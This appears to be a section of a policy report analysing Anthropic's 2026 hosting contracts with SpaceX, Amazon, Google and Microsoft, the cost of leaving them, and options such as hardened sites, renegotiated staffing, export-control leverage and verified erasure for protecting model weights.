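Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX are the easiest of its large hosting contracts to leave. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice, according to a May 2026 SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). A week later, Musk described the deal as a 180-day lease (CNA, *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic*). The two accounts roughly agree, because neither company could give notice for the first three months under the terms in SpaceX's final prospectus in June (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*), which makes the minimum term about 180 days.

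By October the companies had changed these terms, expanding the deal to about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity and postponing the first date for giving notice. One agreement is non-cancelable until January 2027 and another until March 2027. Anthropic disclosed only the months, so the earliest date it could leave falls between April 1 and May 1, 2027 for the first agreement, and between May 30 and June 29 for the second.

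Anthropic's contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft are take-or-pay and much harder to leave. The table's exit terms come from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), and its minimums come from an amended filing reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The row on Google's own contract with SpaceX comes from *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026).

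| Customer and host | Payment | How the customer can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and SpaceX | About $3.1 billion a month at full capacity | 90 days' notice, starting in January or March 2027 |
| Google and SpaceX | $920 million a month | 90 days' notice, starting in 2027 |
| Anthropic and Amazon | At least $110.0 billion through April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the problem |
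| Anthropic and Google | At least $121.3 billion through July 2033 | Only after a similar breach by Google |
| Anthropic and Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion through May 2033 | Only after a similar breach by Microsoft, though Anthropic can cancel parts covering capacity that Microsoft never delivered |

A host does not breach its contract just because a customer's model becomes more dangerous. Even weak security would be a breach only if the contract required stronger security, and the security terms are not public. Amazon could keep every promise it made in April 2026 and still be unable to protect a model that Anthropic trains in 2028.

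If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Amazon, it has to pay the difference, as Mint's *Explained* describes. Suppose that it spends the $110 billion evenly over the ten years and stops using Amazon after the first. It would still owe

$110 billion × 9/10 = $99 billion,

subject to adjustments and exceptions in the contract. Leaving SpaceX would cost it three months' rent.

Anthropic's right to end the SpaceX contract has a drawback, because SpaceX has the same right. SpaceX asked for the short term, and Musk said it might need the computing power back "if compute gets super tight". Anthropic would then have 90 days to move its models, possibly to whichever host had room rather than the one with the best security. Musk promised a "reasonable off-ramp" in a post on X, but the disclosed terms require only the notice period.

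### What it would cost to leave SpaceX

Suppose that on April 1, 2027, Anthropic decides to leave SpaceX entirely and replace the capacity with a hardened data center built for SL4 or SL5. The same day, it gives notice under both agreements and starts construction at a site that already has power.

The number of chips in the October deal is not public, so the example assumes the same price per chip as in June, when $1.25 billion a month paid for about 325,000 Nvidia chips. It also assumes the same power per chip as at Colossus 1. Construction takes 18 to 24 months, the range that Brancucci and colleagues gave for an ordinary US data center, and activating the extra security takes up to six months more. The example assumes revenue of $2.08 per dollar of computing, which is what Anthropic earned in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most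 of its compute goes to R&D*.

| Item | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rent during the notice period | 3 months × $3.1 billion | $9.3 billion |
| Chips lost | 325,000 × 3.1 ÷ 1.25 | About 806,000 |
| Power lost | 806,000 chips × 300 MW ÷ 220,000 chips | About 1,100 MW |
| Time without the capacity | 18 to 30 months − 3 months' notice | 15 to 27 months |
| Revenue lost, minus rent saved | $3.1 billion × (2.08 − 1) | About $3.3 billion a month, or $50 billion to $90 billion in total |

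Anthropic could easily afford the rent for the notice period. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to figures quoted by thezvi, and three months' rent would use about 7 percent of that. Losing the capacity would cost at least five times as much in missed revenue. This estimate is crude, since it treats all computing as equally profitable and assumes that Anthropic can't rent anything else in the meantime. But replacements are hard to find, and Tom's Hardware links Anthropic's current revenue to capacity that it bought 12 to 18 months ahead.

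Deciding to leave earlier could cost more. If Anthropic had wanted to leave on December 1, 2026, the second agreement might not have ended until June 29, 2027. Paying the full rate for those seven months would cost at most about $22 billion, and less if the first agreement ended sooner.

Construction can be much faster than the example assumes. xAI assembled the original Colossus 1, with 100,000 chips, in about 122 days, according to The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk clarifies SpaceX’s Colossus AI lease with Anthropic* (2026). A developer that copied this approach could close the gap in capacity sooner, but the new building probably wouldn't be hardened either. A hardened site of 1,100 MW could take longer than 30 months if it needed a new grid connection.

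Leaving can also reduce a developer's financing. Amazon has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under their commercial agreements. Google's offer of up to $20 billion depends partly on conditions in certain agreements with other computing suppliers. Zinner doesn't say which suppliers, but a developer that moved out of a host's buildings for security reasons might fail to meet such a condition just when it needed money for a new site.

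### Keeping the contract and moving the model

A developer can avoid most of these costs by keeping the contract and continuing to pay for the less secure site, running ordinary models there, and putting the dangerous model somewhere better protected. If this works, early siting decisions constrain the developer much less than they seem to, because the old site remains useful and only one model has to move.

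The take-or-pay terms may even allow it, because Anthropic promised Amazon a minimum amount of spending on cloud services and the published terms don't tie that money to particular buildings. If Amazon had a hardened site with room, Anthropic might be able to spend the money there. It is not public whether Anthropic has a right to choose the site or can only request it.

Placement works well for a few internal copies. At least 35 of the H100 chips discussed earlier are necessary to hold one copy of a model with 2,800 GB of weights. A hundred copies would need 3,500 chips, which at Colossus 1's power per chip comes to

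3,500 × 300 MW ÷ 220,000 ≈ 5 MW.

A developer could find 5 MW of power in one secure building, and a small site is easier to guard. A team that only wanted to test the model's dangerous abilities could work with even less power.

The site has to be much bigger if the developer also trains the model there and uses it for research. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. At SpaceX's June price of about $3,850 per chip per month, that would rent about 257,000 chips for the six months, which would draw about 350 MW. Some of this work involves smaller models and could stay on ordinary sites. But according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Anthropic's models wrote 90 percent of the contributions to its code in September, so confining the best model to a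 small building would slow most of the company's engineering.

### When the dangerous model is the main product

Serving the model to customers is a harder test. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, or about $397 million a month. At the same price per chip, this corresponds to

$397 million ÷ $3,850 ≈ 103,000 chips, or about 140 MW.

Anthropic's quarterly revenue then grew quickly to $16.8 billion in the third quarter, slightly more than in the whole first half of the year. If the cost of serving customers grew in proportion, serving them in the third quarter would have required about 290 MW, nearly all of Colossus 1's capacity. This estimate could be well off, because Anthropic uses several kinds of chip at different prices and serving had been getting cheaper relative to revenue.

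On these figures, one large hardened site could have served all of Anthropic's customers in 2026. The scale of demand alone therefore doesn't prevent a developer from keeping a dangerous model at secure sites, at least if it already has one that large. A developer that had prepared only a 50 MW site could serve about a sixth of its third-quarter traffic there, and would have to ration the model, raise its price or put copies in less secure places.

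Network connections are a bigger problem than size. The SL5 draft assumes an air gap and a strict limit on outgoing data, while a public service has to accept requests from millions of strangers and send answers back. The limit of 15 megabytes a day calculated earlier would allow only 10,000 people one 250-word answer each. A model that serves the public can't operate within that limit, so the developer has to accept a lower security level for it even in a hardened building. RAND's inference site could serve a few important users over restricted links, but RAND didn't propose it for general commercial service.

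Selling a model through other companies makes it harder to control where the model runs. Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Mint's *Explained*. These companies could in principle forward their customers' requests to a hardened site instead of running the model themselves, but that would add delay for distant customers and might break rules that require data to stay in a region. The cloud companies would also have to agree, and an equal-availability term like the one FTC staff found might give them grounds to refuse.

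Separating models by site also conflicts with how Anthropic runs its computing. The company treats all its capacity as one shared resource, and its software distributes work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. To keep a model out of certain sites, a developer would have to build that restriction into the software, and a mistake could send the weights to the wrong host within minutes. Idle machines at the protected site would also be expensive, because demand has consistently exceeded Anthropic's computing power.

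A developer can use placement if it sells a less capable model widely and keeps the dangerous one for internal use and a few vetted customers. It then gives up revenue from its best model, and competitors may sell something similar without the restriction. Placement therefore suits a developer that can afford to withhold a model. If a developer has to sell the model everywhere to pay its computing bills, the earlier decisions about sites still largely determine how secure the weights are.

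### Renegotiating access and staffing

Staffing can change quickly. Microsoft removed its engineers in China from the Pentagon's cloud within days of ProPublica's first report. A developer could ask its host for better-screened technicians, two-person access, cameras the developer controls, or an end to remote administration. None of these requires a new building, and together they could move a well-built site from SL2 to SL3, but they can't add shielding or replace chips.

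The host has to agree, though, and a developer has less power over its host than the Pentagon had over Microsoft. The threat to leave is weak when computing is scarce. SpaceX told US regulators that Anthropic's capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers", or used for SpaceX's own models. The threat is even weaker from a take-or-pay customer, because the host gets paid even if the customer leaves. The customer can still offer something in return, such as a new order or payment for the guards. Amazon also has a reason to agree, because it has an investment in Anthropic to protect.

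A developer has the most influence over a host when it is buying more compute. Anthropic and SpaceX amended their agreements between May and October 2026, while Anthropic was expanding its order, which shows that a large host will reopen a contract after a few months. In the disclosed terms, the expansion came with a later date for giving notice. Anthropic may have obtained better security in the same negotiations, but neither company has said so.

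Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases the chips itself, while partners supply land, power and day-to-day operations. This separates its commitments for buildings from those for the hardware inside, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. A developer that leases its own chips could keep them while replacing a careless operator, or move them to a better building, if both contracts allow it. But the leases themselves are hard to end. Anthropic has about $161.2 billion in largely non-cancelable equipment leases related to Broadcom, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026).

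### Asking a government to intervene

If a host won't act, a government can revoke an export license, refuse to renew an approval, or make new shipments of chips depend on better security. These powers are most useful abroad, since a site in the United States doesn't need an export license.

BIS can probably act fast. Its July 2026 rule for the UAE took effect the day BIS made it public, without a request for comments first, because the law exempts such rules from the usual notice and waiting period. BIS could presumably remove a company from the list as quickly as it added one. According to the Federal Register, it judges requests for approval case by case and considers a company's record of compliance.

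Withdrawing approval mainly stops new chips from arriving. The installed chips and the weights stay in the building, and the conditions that once applied to G42's earlier chips have probably lapsed. Withdrawal could even make theft more tempting, because a host that expects no more American chips has less to lose by copying a model. A government that wants to protect weights should therefore get the model out, or at least stop the release of its keys, before it announces the withdrawal.

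A government order might also help a developer leave a take-or-pay contract. If the order barred the developer from running a model at sites below a certain security level, the developer could argue that it had no choice but to leave. But the developer could still run other models there, so the host would have a good argument for full payment.

### Erasing the weights

A developer that moves its model also has to deal with the copies it leaves behind. It can overwrite them, destroy the keys to encrypted copies, or have someone shred the drives. Each method provides a different kind of evidence that the weights can't be recovered.

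Destroying the encryption key is the quickest way to cut off access to model weights left at a site. A developer that runs its own key server knows that the server no longer has the key and will not release it again. But the developer doesn't know whether someone copied the key earlier or read the unencrypted weights from a running machine.

Shredding gives good evidence about individual drives. A witness checks each drive's serial number against the list of drives installed at the site and watches the machine destroy the drive. The list has to be complete, and technicians at a large data center replace failed drives all the time, so the developer needs records from the first day.

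Overwriting is the hardest to verify from a distance, because a dishonest host can report that it has deleted a file and keep it. There is a way to test a single machine:

1. The developer sends it enough random data to fill all of its storage. Random data can't be compressed, so the machine can store it only by overwriting everything else.
2. The developer then sends a new random number and asks for a fingerprint calculated from that number and all the stored data.
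3. If the answer is right, the machine held all the random data when it replied, and had no room for the weights.

The test fails if the machine has storage that the developer doesn't know about, or if another machine stores the random data and answers for it. Compression makes the first problem worse. If an attacker can shrink weights by a factor of 100, as Brown and his co-authors found at the top of their range, a 2,800 GB model fits in

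2,800 GB ÷ 100 = 28 GB.

The developer would have to account for all the storage at the site except 28 GB, which is less than many phones hold. It might manage this in a dedicated building with a complete inventory and no outside connection during the test. It couldn't do so in a multi-tenant cloud, because it can't fill other customers' drives with random numbers.

Even a perfect test can't detect a copy that someone has already taken. Copying leaves the original unchanged, so a site from which a thief copied the weights last year looks the same after erasure as one where nothing happened. Suppose, with an invented figure, that a host has a 5 percent chance per year of losing the weights. After two years, the chance that someone has already stolen them is

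1 − 0.95² ≈ 10 percent.

Erasing the weights avoids the next year's 5 percent risk but doesn't reduce the existing 10 percent risk. That makes erasure worthwhile, but it can't make up for having sent the model to the site. A developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities before copying it to rented machines may avoid having to erase it later.

### Terms that keep an exit open

A developer can prepare for all of this when it signs the contract. The last two columns of the table are based on the contracts and rules described here and in earlier sections.

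| Term | Closest public precedent | What the precedent lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The developer may leave if the host fails a security test, or if a model needs a level the site can't reach | Anthropic's right to leave its three cloud contracts after a serious breach; the 90-day notice at SpaceX | No published AI contract ties termination to a model's capabilities |
| The developer may inspect the site, the staff records and the logs | The Pentagon's rules for hosts, and its recommendation to use its own cameras | The Pentagon can withhold authorization from a host, which a developer can't do |
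| The developer may move into a dedicated hall or building | Amazon's Rainier campus, which is reserved for Anthropic's models | Reserved space is not necessarily hardened |
| Spending at a more secure site counts toward the minimum | Amazon's minimum, which is an amount of money | No public right to choose the site |
| A host that ends the contract must allow time for a secure move and let the developer witness the erasure | Musk's promise of an "off-ramp" | A binding duty |
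| An export approval comes up for review on a set date | The approval of G42 and Core42, which must reapply to keep it unless they become US companies by April 6, 2027 | Conditions on chips already installed |

Security-triggered termination is the most valuable of these and the hardest to get. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) explains that hosts can borrow money to build because the tenant has promised to pay. Some of Anthropic's power agreements run for 20 years. A lender would worry about a tenant that could leave because of its own test results, and might suspect that the tenant would claim a security problem to get out of the contract when demand fell.

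To reduce that worry, the contract could have an independent assessor decide whether the trigger applied and require the developer to pay a fee that covers the host's remaining debt. A right to move to a better site run by the same host would be cheaper still, because the host would keep the revenue. If computing stays as scarce as SpaceX told regulators, a host could also lease the empty building to someone else at little loss. But in a shortage the host doesn't need to offer such a term, so a developer will probably have to pay for it.

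The review date in an export approval would be more useful if the company's duties lasted as long as the chips. BIS could approve a company for a year at a time and require it to protect every chip it had received. It could also require a plan for removing foreign developers' weights if the approval ended.

Anthropic can still ask for such terms. It has committed to buy another $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity based on Google's chips, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. The amount depends on prices and deployment conditions that are not yet final. The first deliveries would come in the period when the SL5 Task Force wants developers to have the option of SL5.
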